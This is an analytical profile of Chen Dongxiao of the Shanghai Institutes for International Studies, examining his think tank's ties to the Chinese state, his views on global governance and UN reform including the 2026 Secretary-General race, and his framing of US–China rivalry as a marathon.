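# Chen Dongxiao of SIIS on global governance, US–China relations and artificial intelligence

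## Who Chen Dongxiao is and how a Chinese think-tank president speaks in public

Chen Dongxiao is a Chinese scholar of international relations and president of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a state-funded foreign-policy think tank. He works on the United Nations, China's foreign policy and US–China relations. Much of what he argues in public is about global governance, meaning the institutions, rules and habits through which states handle problems none can solve alone. He thinks it is failing, and blames a shortage of common sense, shared values and collective action that he calls the "CSC deficit". He has worked far less on artificial intelligence, although he edited an SIIS report on AI rules in 2023.

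Chen took his doctorate at Fudan University in Shanghai. His official SIIS biography, *Chen Dongxiao*, lists research commissioned by the national social science foundation, the Foreign Ministry, the Finance Ministry and the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy towards the island. He is chief editor of *China Quarterly of International Strategic Studies*, an English-language journal that SIIS publishes with a Singapore press. He has also written a book on global security governance and the reform of the UN's security mechanisms, and sits on the Shanghai government's panel of policy advisers, according to the author's note to *中美处于“不对称竞争” 美“合围”中国难获认同* (2020), his essay on US–China competition for a Shanghai newspaper.

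Chen has also advised international bodies. In 2016 the UN's Economic and Social Council announced a team to advise member states on the future of the UN's development work (United Nations, *Experts from civil society, governments, academia and international organisations named*, 2016). InDepthNews listed Chen among its 12 advisers, who served under two co-chairs, a former head of the International Labour Organization and a former head of the UN Environment Programme. By June, IISD (2016) reported, the team had recommended a single board for sustainable development, a Deputy Secretary-General responsible for the subject, and country coordinators independent of every UN agency. Chen also belongs to the expert group of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum centred on the Southeast Asian states, and advises China's Foreign Ministry on economic diplomacy. A biography from Peking University's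 Institute of International and Strategic Studies (2025) calls him a "senior policy adviser to the government", so when he comments on Chinese foreign policy, he is discussing the work of a government he advises.

### SIIS and the bodies above it

SIIS dates from 1960, and its first president was a serving vice mayor of Shanghai. Yan Wei, who interviewed Chen's predecessor Yang Jiemian for *Beijing Review* around the institute's fiftieth anniversary, described the early SIIS as small, secretive and devoted solely to supplying the government with information. It is much more public now. In its *Introduction*, SIIS describes itself as a government-affiliated policy adviser with Foreign Ministry accreditation. It has six research institutes, eight regional studies centres, and a joint centre on cyberspace governance with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the top-level body for internet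 policy.

Shanghai's public budget supplies 56.07 million yuan, or 87%, of SIIS's 64.46 million yuan budget for 2026, according to the institute's *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026). Most of the rest is income from the institute's own professional activities. Ten years earlier, according to SIIS's *2016年上海国际问题研究院预算编制说明* (2016), the total was 41.55 million yuan, all of it public money. The 2026 budget includes 3.13 million yuan for academic exchange, which SIIS says is meant to improve the international image of China and Shanghai through "academic diplomacy" and to raise China's "discourse power", the capacity to set the terms of international debate. The institute's formal duties include advising the central and city governments. A Communist Party office inside SIIS handles personnel.

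*Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence* (Xin, 2019) describes a system of dual leadership at SIIS. The Shanghai government funds the institute, decides appointments and occasionally gives directions on a particular piece of research, while the Foreign Ministry in Beijing issues most of the guidance on what SIIS studies. Some SIIS researchers whom Xin interviewed disliked the label "provincial-level think tank" and spoke of very direct channels to the top leadership, but later conceded that the institute depends on Shanghai for its money.

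Xin tried to measure these ties by counting meetings held from the third quarter of 2014 to the third quarter of 2017 on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of trade and infrastructure links abroad. Xin used the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), which belongs to the Foreign Ministry, as the comparison.

| Keynote speakers at Belt and Road meetings, by Xin's count | SIIS (144 meetings) | CIIS (86 meetings) |
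|---|---|---|
| From the Foreign Ministry system | 18 (12.5%) | 39 (45.3%) |
| From central economic ministries and agencies | 11 (7.6%) | 10 (11.6%) |
| From provincial-level government, including Shanghai | 20 (13.9%) | 6 (7%) |

Xin nevertheless concludes that SIIS has closer ties to Beijing than to Shanghai, because Shanghai officials hardly ever spoke at the workshops, regular dialogues and lectures where, Xin says, insiders exchange the information that matters. That seems plausible, but those three formats account for only about 19 of the 144 meetings. Xin also points to personal ties. Yang Jiemian is the younger brother of Yang Jiechi, who at the time ran the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Yang Jiemian still chairs SIIS's academic advisory council. Xin is not a complete outsider either, since the study came out of three research projects with Chinese state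 funding and Xin works at Shanghai International Studies University, where Chen is an adjunct professor.

*Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report from the Berlin institute MERICS, sorts Chinese think tanks by their distance from the state. "Official" ones are units of central or local government, "semi-official" ones belong to universities or similar public bodies, and "civil" ones have no public parent. The report does not classify SIIS, but SIIS looks official by this definition because it has city funding and a rank in Shanghai's bureaucracy. It is still not in the first tier, because the report's list of 29 national key think tanks, whose work can reach the top leadership, includes CIIS and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences but not SIIS.

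Much of SIIS's work is Track 2 dialogue, in which scholars and former officials from different countries hold talks outside official negotiations. When serving officials join, the talks are called Track 1.5. In October 2025, for instance, SIIS (2025) reported a meeting between Chen and two visiting groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, on the danger of accidental escalation between the United States and China. Chen defended such talks in a CSIS podcast (2025) from Washington. SIIS's *Visits* page shows Chen receiving a Saudi prince in October 2026 and the institute hosting the head of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in November.

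SIIS's "unofficial" exchanges are not entirely separate from the government. An Indonesian think tank co-organised an Asia-Pacific security workshop in July 2026 with more than 30 scholars and experts, but SIIS also credits the "guidance and support" of the Foreign Ministry's Asian department in *The Ninth International Workshop on Building Regional Security Architecture in the Asia-Pacific* (2026).

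### What Chen wants think tanks to do

Chen set out his view of this work in a November interview with the Shanghai daily Xinmin Evening News (2021). He argues that communication across borders depends on who speaks, what they say, how they say it, and to whom. He thinks think tanks do well on all four because they bring experts together, coin concepts, set agendas and run the forums where foreign elites meet. To show that they are also credible, he cites American polling in which the public trusts think tanks more than government or the media because it associates them with expertise and reason. He names no poll, though this is his only evidence that audiences believe think tanks. He says Western institutes put so much effort into public influence because they treat it as their lifeline.

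Chen rates Chinese institutes poorly by comparison. He says some care about internal deliberation and neglect explaining things to outsiders. (He plays on two similar Chinese words, *yishi*, discussing affairs, and *xushi*, telling a story.) Others try to reach foreigners but don't know how, so their message doesn't get through or even does harm. This is fairly blunt for the head of a state institute, though he is judging them by what the party centre requires of them.

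He says this is urgent because others still shape China's image, even though the country has grown in power, and Western impressions of China don't match the real country. He quotes Xi Jinping's May 2021 instruction to build discourse power that matches China's national strength, and calls the contest over discourse power the most important arena in the struggle for leadership of the international order.

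Chen proposes three principles for dealing with foreigners, which he calls in English the "three Es". Equality means dropping hostility and neither looking up to the other side nor looking down on it. Exchange means communicating in both directions, because otherwise it is preaching. Empathy means listening carefully and looking at a disagreement from the other side's position. The purpose is to reduce misperception on both sides.

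Chen then makes five demands of Shanghai's think tanks. The first is to treat the management of ideology as their most important task. The second is to serve national diplomacy and the city's development by creating a favourable climate of opinion. The other three are practical demands to publish in more languages, build more platforms for exchange and make better use of new media. Chen offers SIIS's own record as a model, including seven English-language reports on China's handling of Covid-19 and more than 20 video seminars with American scholars.

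The three Es are hard to reconcile with the first two demands. An exchange in which one side has settled its conclusions beforehand is close to the preaching that Chen warns against. The interview fits two readings. Chen may believe that an accurate picture of China would also be a favourable one, and so see no conflict. Or a think-tank president speaking in a Chinese newspaper may have to state the political demands before getting to the practical advice.

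In the August 2020 essay, Chen writes that the more Chinese speakers stress the "Chinese characteristics" of their political language without explaining it, the more likely foreigners are to misunderstand it or deliberately distort it. He recommends using concepts that both sides already share, and his main example is sustainable development. The UN was then calling for a new social contract centred on people rather than things, and Chen suggests presenting China's "people-centred development" as closely related to that idea. His advice is meant for officials at every level as well as scholars, and he adds that a modest manner helps.

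Other Chinese scholars have made similar complaints. Grünberg and Stec describe a seminar in Beijing in October 2023 at which prominent think-tank figures complained about slow approval for foreign contacts and travel, and about official messaging that kept them from adapting their arguments to a foreign audience. SIIS's 2026 budget cuts the allowance for official trips abroad by a third, to 300,000 yuan.

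But better vocabulary can only help so much. Grünberg and Stec argue that Chinese scholars lost their audience in Europe because of what China did, citing its economic pressure on Lithuania, its zero-Covid policy and its support for Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Chen's diagnosis barely allows for the possibility that foreigners understand a Chinese policy well and still dislike it.

### Influence or relay?

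As Chen describes it, a think tank should study the world and also win people over to China's view of it. He does both in his public statements, often in the same paragraph. It remains unclear whether people like him help make Chinese policy or mainly pass it on.

Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, argues that these experts have real influence and uses SIIS as one example. Mokry traced ideas from expert debates into official speeches and found that analysts at SIIS and at an institute in Guangdong had contributed to Beijing's growing emphasis on reforming global economic governance. Their reports identified faults in the existing system, which gave the government a rationale for reform, and described how change might come about. In Mokry's account, influence depends on how close an expert is to the party-state and how much the leadership wants advice. SIIS counts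 as relatively distant, but demand for think-tank work rose sharply from 2015, when a central guideline directed government agencies to share their needs and consult more widely.

This is the best evidence that SIIS matters, though it concerns the institute's analysts rather than Chen in particular, and official rhetoric, which can change without a change in policy. Chen may be closer to Beijing than the institute's classification suggests. Mokry describes the leaders of such institutes as having little part in government advisory groups, but Chen advises the Foreign Ministry.

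The East Asian Institute's *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), from Singapore, calls think tanks that are nominally independent or academic "white gloves" of the party-state, fronts through which it can act without appearing to. It adds that closer affiliation often brings more prominence, which makes reputation a poor guide to independence. Grünberg and Stec argue that Chinese think tanks must keep to Beijing's talking points with foreigners, both in Track 2 meetings and in print. Some of Xin's data are consistent with this view. Central government documents on the Belt and Road first peaked in the second quarter of 2015, one quarter before meetings at SIIS and CIIS did. In 2016 and 2017 the peaks coincided. Xin thinks the think tanks follow the leaders' ideas, but that officials also pick up ideas at the meetings.

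However, public statements alone cannot settle whether a scholar is relaying policy, because the relay view can account for both agreement and dissent. Grünberg and Stec themselves warn against treating all Chinese scholars alike, and cite Feng Yujun of Fudan University, who has consistently criticized Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They offer three explanations for such dissent: courage, official tolerance because the dissent is useful, or a role assigned by the state. Chinese leaders write comments on the reports that reach them and order new research through the same channel. Those reports and comments could settle the question, but outsiders seldom see them.

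When a phrase of Chen's matches one of Xi's, the match is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Chen may have picked it up from a speech, both may have taken it from the same internal paper, or an SIIS report may have come first. Dates help a little. In the 2021 interview the order is clear, because Chen quotes Xi's instruction and then elaborates on it. His criticism of Chinese institutes is better evidence of his own judgement, because someone merely relaying the official message would not have needed to say that it was putting people off.

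## Why cooperation fails and how Chen would reform the United Nations

Chen thinks states fail to cooperate largely because they no longer agree on what is happening to them. He set out the three parts of his "CSC deficit" in *Welcoming Remarks by Dr. CHEN Dongxiao* at a development seminar. SIIS organised the seminar with the New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded. The remarks are undated, but Chen describes the world as "halfway to 2030", the deadline for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which suggests he spoke in 2023.

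Chen uses "common sense" to mean a shared understanding of where the world is now. He thinks "oversimplified and over-dichotomized narratives", such as democracy against autocracy and security against development, have stifled cooperation that was otherwise possible. He wants people to start from the fact that the SDGs are still far from being met.

The shortage of values concerns who "we" are. Chen blames identity politics, populism and ideological talk for hiding how much countries already have in common. As evidence, he compares the terms that different groups use. Investors rate companies on environmental, social and governance standards. A European think tank has an approach called SAGE, for solidarity, agency, material gains and environmental sustainability. Beijing promotes "high-quality development", which is supposed to be green, balanced, innovative, open and inclusive. Chen finds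 these largely compatible, and they are, but the terms are so broad that few governments would reject any of them. People who divide the world into democracies and autocracies are mostly arguing about elections, courts and a free press, which don't appear on Chen's list.

Finally, Chen says collective action lacks a common agenda. He calls for a "huge, dynamic upscaling" of finance for global commons and public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. SIIS (2021) reported that he had already urged China, Europe and the United States, at their online summit on multilateralism in April 2021, to provide more public goods, save the ecosystem, cooperate on science and oppose "vaccine nationalism", in which governments secure vaccines for their own people first.

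Vaccines show a weakness in the argument. Governments can agree on the facts and even the values but still not act, because each answers to its own voters or wants others to pay. So fixing the first two shortages may do little to fix the third.

Chen's institute has also put the causes in a different order. The president's message in its annual report for 2019 (SIIS, 2020) began with strategic competition among the great powers, then described their falling willingness to cooperate and a growing "trust deficit" in global governance. This order makes hostile narratives look more like a symptom of rivalry, whereas the seminar remarks present them as a cause.

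### Genuine multilateralism

Chen restated the same three terms positively at an SIIS symposium on 24 May 2023. SIIS (2023) reported that he proposed a "CSC model" as China's way of building "true multilateralism". He also asked countries to be patient, respect each other, care about each other's interests and avoid double standards. These requests describe how cooperative states behave, and SIIS's summary includes no steps for getting uncooperative states to do the same.

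"True" or "genuine" multilateralism is Xi's phrase. Beijing Review traces it to his April 2021 speech at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. Chen gave his summit speech the same month. The phrase means cooperation that is based on the UN Charter and open to all states, rather than limited to blocs of like-minded countries. Chen told the symposium that there was a "general consensus" on the Charter and international law as its basis, and he welcomed the view that it should focus on developing countries' interests. But the foreign speakers came from the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and none came from the United States or Europe, where the Chinese version of the idea meets the most resistance.

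The symposium discussed *Rebuilding Consensus*, a report that SIIS wrote with the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a research institute under China's state foreign-language publisher. Zhao Long, of SIIS's institute for global governance, summarised it. He said there was a profound divide over what multilateralism is, partly because of different ideas of security. In collective security, all members of a system promise to act together against an aggressor, including one of their own, while in an alliance a smaller group promises to defend its members against outsiders. Zhao contrasted these two ideas, along with others such as "exclusive" and "common" security. He recommended that states reassure one another and give up unilateral moves that bypass the UN's collective security mechanism.

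A well-known weakness of that mechanism is that the Security Council has to authorise the response, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it, so the Council cannot act against one of them. Chen chaired the opening of an earlier SIIS event under the same title. SIIS's *Roundtable of Global Review Rebuilding Consensus* (2022) dates that event to 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Advising a country in Ukraine's position to rely on the UN's mechanism comes close to telling it to do without help. But Article 51 of the Charter also permits collective self-defence, and NATO rests on that article, so alliances and the UN system contrast less sharply than Zhao's pairs suggest.

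### Chen's ideal secretary-general

Chen discusses the UN in a short contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The United Nations at Eighty*, a September 2025 collection from think tanks around the world. He writes that great-power rivalry has paralysed the Security Council and made it "a stage for vetoes and posturing". In his view, the UN's structure is out of date because it doesn't reflect the weight of emerging economies, and its inefficiency hampers work on climate change and AI. The UN faces a $2.4 billion funding gap in 2025, and more than a third of the SDGs are stagnating or going backwards.

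Chen's remedy depends mostly on who becomes the next secretary-general. He thinks the new leader should first be a diplomat who can mediate between the big powers and act as a "brake on fragmentation". He also wants someone with the moral courage to speak up for marginalised countries and communities. As a reformer, the secretary-general should bring the UN into line with the Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in 2024, and make its research more useful to governments, particularly in the Global South. As a manager, he or she should publish value-for-money figures, merge overlapping offices and promote leaders from the Global South.

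Chen's managerial advice is his most concrete, and it resembles what the UN advisory team he sat on recommended in 2016. A secretary-general could also carry out much of it without waiting for the great powers to reconcile. The funding gap is harder to fix. Chen doesn't say who is responsible for it, but Héctor Cárdenas of the Mexican Council on Foreign Relations writes in the same collection that by the spring of 2025 the United States owed the UN roughly $1.5 billion and China nearly $600 million.

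Chen proposes no change to the veto, even though he mentions vetoes in his opening paragraph. He also doesn't say which emerging economies should get seats on the Council. Other contributors go further in pieces of about the same length. Martín García Moritán, from Argentina, wants reform to limit the veto. Yasushi Kudo, from Japan, says the veto is at the root of his country's loss of faith in the UN. If the permanent members cannot show how they will protect peace, Kudo wants the General Assembly to propose rebuilding the whole organisation.

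Chen's silence has a practical defence. All five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter, so each can block the loss of its own veto. Cárdenas says every plan for reforming the Council crosses some permanent member's red line. But China is one of the five, and Chen, as an adviser to its Foreign Ministry, has an obvious reason not to raise the subject.

### The selection of 2026

The UN has spent much of 2026 trying to choose a successor to Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, but had not done so by 4 December.

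Governments nominate the candidates, who publish a vision statement and their campaign finances and then take part in webcast dialogues, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Security Council decides in private. Its 15 members hold secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion", as The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) explains. In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which show whether a veto is likely. The winner needs at least nine votes and no veto. The General Assembly then makes the appointment and has never rejected the Council's choice.

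The Council needed six rounds to pick Guterres in 2016. This time, Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) described a stalemate on 20 November, and a tenth poll on 30 November did not break it. These are the four candidates whose results appear in both The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026):

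| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 or 7 (the reports differ) | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The candidates' backgrounds and promises matched much of what Chen had asked for. Grynspan is a former vice-president who runs the UN's trade body, so she has experience of both development and management. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reported that Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised UN reform, new sources of money and help in ending wars from Ukraine to Sudan. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian nominated by Tonga, promised to modernise the Security Council and deal with development debt. She said she wanted to be a leader and not a manager,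 whereas Chen wants a secretary-general who is both.

Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told ABC News that by early December most diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh. Nusseibeh had cut the number of permanent members against her from three to one in ten days. Human rights groups object to her because of accusations, which her government denies, that the Emirates backed a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war. The accusations ought to count against her on Chen's test of speaking for the marginalised, yet fewer permanent members opposed her than any of the other three.

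The ballots are secret, so outsiders can't tell which powers objected to whom, or why. Still, Szymon Zaręba of the Polish Institute of International Affairs predicted something like this in the 2025 collection. He wanted an outspoken secretary-general who would remind the permanent members of their duties, but thought such a person was unlikely to win because all five had to agree. Chen's list has the same problem, since a mediator must be acceptable to every great power and a candidate's moral courage gives each of them a reason to object.

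The deadlock is also awkward for the CSC diagnosis. In December 2025 the permanent members told an open Council debate what they were looking for, which TRT World's *UNSC members urge reform, accountability as Guterres' term nears end* (2025) summarized as reform, accountability and a return to the UN's core mandate. This overlaps with what Chen wants, yet a year later they still couldn't agree on a candidate. Perhaps they meant different things by "reform", and Chen could call that a shortage of common sense. But it seems at least as likely that they understood each other and wanted different candidates.

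A better leader would probably help somewhat. Gowan told The Straits Times that an untidy selection could be worth putting up with if the great powers then pay attention to the winner. Critics say Guterres lacks that kind of influence because he fell out with Washington and Moscow. But Lawrence Anderson, a Singaporean contributor to the 2025 collection, points out that the UN had its dramatic successes in the early 1990s, over Kuwait and Cambodia, when the major powers were cooperating. The veto existed then too, so this history supports Chen's claim that rivalry is the underlying problem. It also suggests that the secretary-general depends on great-power cooperation more than he or she creates it. If the post falls vacant, even the managerial reforms will have to wait, because without a secretary-general, says former UN official Daniel Safran-Hon, nobody can make senior appointments or do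 the budget.

### Reform or replacement?

Western critics of China's approach worry less about how the UN is managed than about what China wants it to protect. Hass, in *China’s Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, describes a Chinese programme to move power away from liberal democracies and protect states' freedom to govern their populations as they see fit. On this reading, "genuine multilateralism" protects sovereignty and China's own interests. Appealing to the Charter doesn't settle the matter, because the Charter includes commitments to both sovereign equality and respect for human rights, and governments can choose which to stress.

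The criticism fits Chen only in part. He leaves political rights out of his shared values and says nothing about China's veto. But a strict defender of sovereignty would have little reason to ask, as Chen does, for a secretary-general who speaks for marginalised communities as well as countries, and whose outlook "transcends individual national interests".

China officially replies that it wants to improve the existing order. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in autumn 2025 that the task was to reform the international system "rather than starting from scratch". *Unpacking Wang Yi's Speech on Global Governance at Lanting Forum*, which gives this translation, accepts his claim and concludes that China supports the UN system but is dissatisfied enough to want to revise it from within. It adds that as the organisations Beijing dominates grow, their effect on the wider order will follow Beijing's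 interests. Ng (2026), in *Sino-centric Multilateralism*, likewise argues that China is not replacing the United States in the international system but is building deep relations of its own. Even a Chinese academic, Gu (2026), in *China’s ‘new multilateralism’*, presents China's new institutions as a challenge to the US-led order. China could therefore keep its promise not to replace the UN and still move a growing share of the world's business to other institutions.

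Wang was promoting the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. Chen's piece, which the Council on Foreign Relations published two days later, doesn't mention the initiative but has a lot in common with it, including a central role for the UN and more say for developing countries. Wang is more specific than Chen about representation, and less specific about how to run the UN's offices. He wants to change the balance of power at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and to make a special arrangement for Africa as the first step in Security Council reform. He blames countries that quit agreements and try to strangle the UN, which is plainly aimed at Washington, while Chen blames "big power rivalries", a phrase that leaves room for China to share the responsibility. Wang doesn't propose limiting the veto either.

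China's new money for the UN is small beside the "upscaling" Chen called for. *Fresh goals at UN to boost multilateralism* (Wu, 2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang pledged $10 million for a new UN facility for cooperation among developing countries. That is less than 0.5% of the gap Chen cites. The article also credits an earlier Chinese programme with mobilising more than $23 billion for development, and it contrasts China's "true multilateralism" with the "exclusive cliques" of other countries.

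Consensus, a theme of Chen's, has since become more prominent in official language. In June 2026 the Chinese government (2026) issued a white paper on global governance, partly to "foster broader consensus". A month earlier, China had held a meeting on the UN Charter as president of the Security Council. Representatives of more than 100 countries came, and Global Times' *'Five reinvigorations' forge consensus on defending multilateralism* (2026) reported that they had "reached important consensus".

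## Competition with the United States as a marathon

Chen blames much of the UN's paralysis on rivalry between great powers, and the rivalry between China and the United States concerns him most. In his August 2020 essay, three months before an American presidential election, he called it "asymmetric strategic competition", a structural and long-term contest between two countries that differ in perceptions, methods, power and domestic politics.

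Chen has two reasons for calling the competition strategic. The first is that power has been moving since the Cold War from the American-led West to non-Western countries, above all China. He thinks this made Washington warier of China's revival and turned its policy from "engagement" to competition on every front. The second is that the two countries' systems increasingly compete. In his view, Chinese socialism is maturing and more confident, while American capitalism's faults have piled up since 2000 and Americans have lost much of their faith in their own institutions.

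The second reason is awkward for him, because in the same essay he warns China against the "trap" of an ideological confrontation with the West. The two positions are compatible if each system competes only by producing better results at home. But an American reader could easily take his account of American decline as an ideological challenge.

Chinese writers often describe the shift in power as "the East is rising and the West is declining". According to the president's message in SIIS's annual report for 2019, the trend was adding to the "strategic anxiety" of Western powers. In his essay, Chen treats the trend as reversible because the pandemic could hold developing countries back for years. SIIS used the slogan again in a January 2026 report, but its publications list names no author for the report, which therefore isn't evidence of Chen's own view. Other Chinese writers have become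 more careful with the phrase, and China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, found that Chinese academic journals were using it much less.

### The four asymmetries

Chen starts with perceptions, saying that China wants neither to "bury" American capitalism nor to "transplant" its own model abroad, and doesn't accept that the two countries are fighting over hegemony. He says it wants to reform the existing order so that developing countries have more say. However, Washington can't verify any of this. A country that is losing relative power has reason to prepare for the worst even if its rival is sincere, so the power shift Chen describes makes his reassurance harder to believe.

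He accuses the first Trump administration of stopping at nothing in its choice of policy tools. He says China, by contrast, sees the competition as mainly about economic development and good government at home, and so relies on balanced growth, innovation and better institutions. He compares the rivalry to a marathon, which tests a runner's own endurance, will and tactics, whereas a boxer tries to knock out the opponent. The image implies that Beijing should keep its own pace and not be drawn into a fight. The two sides are still competing, since a marathon also has a winner.

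Chen says the United States is stronger in military power, the economy, technology and alliances. This helps explain the marathon comparison, because the weaker side usually gains more from a long competition than from an early confrontation. The gap has since narrowed, according to *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* (2026), an article in SIIS's journal by Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. They note that the US government called China's economy "near-peer" in its 2025 national security strategy. They describe the relationship as a "strategic stalemate", a term from Mao's writing on the war against Japan, and say it could last for decades. The term is more martial than Chen's "marathon". In Mao's scheme a counter-offensive follows the stalemate, and Wang and Jiang admit that some Chinese scholars dislike the term for that reason.

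The last asymmetry is domestic politics. Chen expected polarisation to keep American policy towards China irrational and erratic for a long time, while Chinese policy stayed steady. This was only partly right. Joe Biden kept up the pressure on China and organised it better, so American policy was more consistent between 2021 and 2024 than Chen had predicted. Policy became unpredictable again under Trump, and a 2026 survey of Chinese experts by CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, warned that this could undo the previous year's truce. But domestic politics has also pushed Trump towards Beijing. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Chinese news site Guancha in September 2026 that Trump wanted China to buy more farm goods, energy and Boeing aircraft before the midterm elections.

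### Entangled interests and the tariff war

Chen gives two reasons why the rivalry won't become a "new Cold War". One is that the two countries' interests are so entangled that prolonged hostility would do both too much harm, which restrains them.

The tariff war of 2025 tested this severely. Chan's *China's Patient Strategy for Meeting the Trump Challenge* (2025) recounts that Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods in early April and Beijing matched it. American tariffs then climbed as high as 145%, according to *Strategic Decoupling and Its Implications for US-China Relations* (2025), from the Singapore institute RSIS. In May negotiators in Geneva agreed to a 90-day truce. The conflict resumed in October, when Trump threatened more tariffs and China targeted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Xi and Trump then met in Busan, South Korea.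 A ShanghaiTech University strategy note (2026) describes the resulting bargain as a tariff truce until November 2026 in return for a pause in China's controls on rare earths and other critical minerals.

Both governments pulled back, as Chen had predicted, but more out of fear than shared interests. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), attributes the truce to each side's recognition that the other could still hurt it. This mutual dependence gives each government a reason to depend less on the other, and RSIS sees both countries gradually disengaging. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that China's share of revenue at Nvidia, the American chipmaker, has fallen from more than 20% to around 5%. If the same happens in other industries, the restraint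 Chen relies on will weaken. Da Wei of Tsinghua University, interviewed by Phoenix Weekly in September 2026, expects neither a complete break nor a return to the old interdependence.

China's overall conduct in 2025 fits the marathon comparison fairly well. China Leadership Monitor describes leaders who kept resources in reserve, concentrated on Asia and didn't aggressively exploit the anger that Trump's tariffs caused elsewhere. The rare-earth controls don't fit, because withholding a material that the other side badly needs strikes directly at it, even in retaliation, and greatly narrows the difference in methods that Chen described in 2020.

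### Did the allies choose sides?

Chen's other reason is that America's allies and partners won't readily choose sides, so Washington can't build an opposing camp and "encircle" China. He added that this holds only if China keeps developing respectful and mutually beneficial relations with those countries.

Events over the next three years counted against this prediction. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the machinery for producing such chips, followed with their own controls in 2023. In December 2025 SIIS itself published "A War in the Making?", a report on military integration between the United States, Japan and South Korea.

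Trade has gone more as Chen expected. In 2025 the European Commission said it would not cut economic ties with China to get a trade deal with Trump, according to a Euronews report in a digest from Beijing's University of International Business and Economics. Even on chips, the allies haven't gone as far as some in Washington want, and a US House committee has advanced the MATCH Act, meant to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Allies have sided with Washington on defence and some sensitive technology but continue to trade with China, so they fall well short of a Cold War bloc.

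Some governments may be reluctant to go further because they fear Beijing's reaction, rather than because of the good relations that Chen recommended. The same digest includes a CNBC report that China would hit back at countries that joined American efforts to isolate it. Trump's foreign policy has also contributed. Wu Xinbo argued in June 2026 that it had fragmented the world, held back the formation of blocs and led some important allies to adjust their relations with China. China has meanwhile put its partnership with Russia ahead of its relations with Europe, and *China rises in an unstable world* (2026), the Swedish National China Centre's study of Chinese scholarly opinion, predicts that this will continue.

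Chen also doubted that the West was united enough to form a camp. In 2020 some observers thought that China's pandemic diplomacy was strengthening Western solidarity and might even produce the "larger West" that the American strategist Zbigniew Brzezinski had once advocated. Chen asked what "the West" meant. The term covers mainly Europe and North America if it is defined by geography and culture, but it also includes many countries in Asia and Latin America if it is defined by liberal values and institutions.

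He thought the West's identity crisis came mostly from within. Globalisation had taken away factories. Ageing societies needed immigrants, whose arrival made some people anxious about the future of a white, Christian way of life. Technology, including AI, was unsettling liberal ideas about the individual. He wrote that politicians find it easier to win votes by pointing at a foreign enemy, but that fear of an enemy can't hold the West together for long.

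This part of the essay has aged well. Wang and Jiang observe that Trump has little interest in Biden's contrast between democracy and authoritarianism. Jin (2026) reports in *Scholars Discuss Future of International Order at Shanghai Forum* that panellists at a Shanghai conference in April 2026 broadly agreed that the American-led order was under significant strain. But Chen considered only China as the external enemy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew Europe and the United States together in 2022 and kept them fairly close until Trump returned to office.

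### The Beijing summit and "strategic stability"

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the White House also used in its fact sheet on the visit. In an interview translated in Pekingnology's *Jia Min* (2026), Jia Min of the Shanghai Development Research Foundation explains that the Chinese reading of the phrase has four parts: cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays within proper limits, differences are manageable, and peace can be expected.

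"Strategic stability" is an old term from nuclear policy for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. It requires both sides to be vulnerable to each other, even if they have very little friendship. The Busan truce looks more like this than like a cooperative relationship.

The word "competition" is more surprising. Wang and Jiang note that in November 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry still said it opposed defining the relationship by competition. Jia calls the word's inclusion in 2026 a major breakthrough. Chen had used it in a Shanghai newspaper almost six years earlier. He wasn't alone, since Wang and Jiang say Chinese academics sometimes used "strategic competition" for convenience. But here at least, he wasn't just repeating the official vocabulary.

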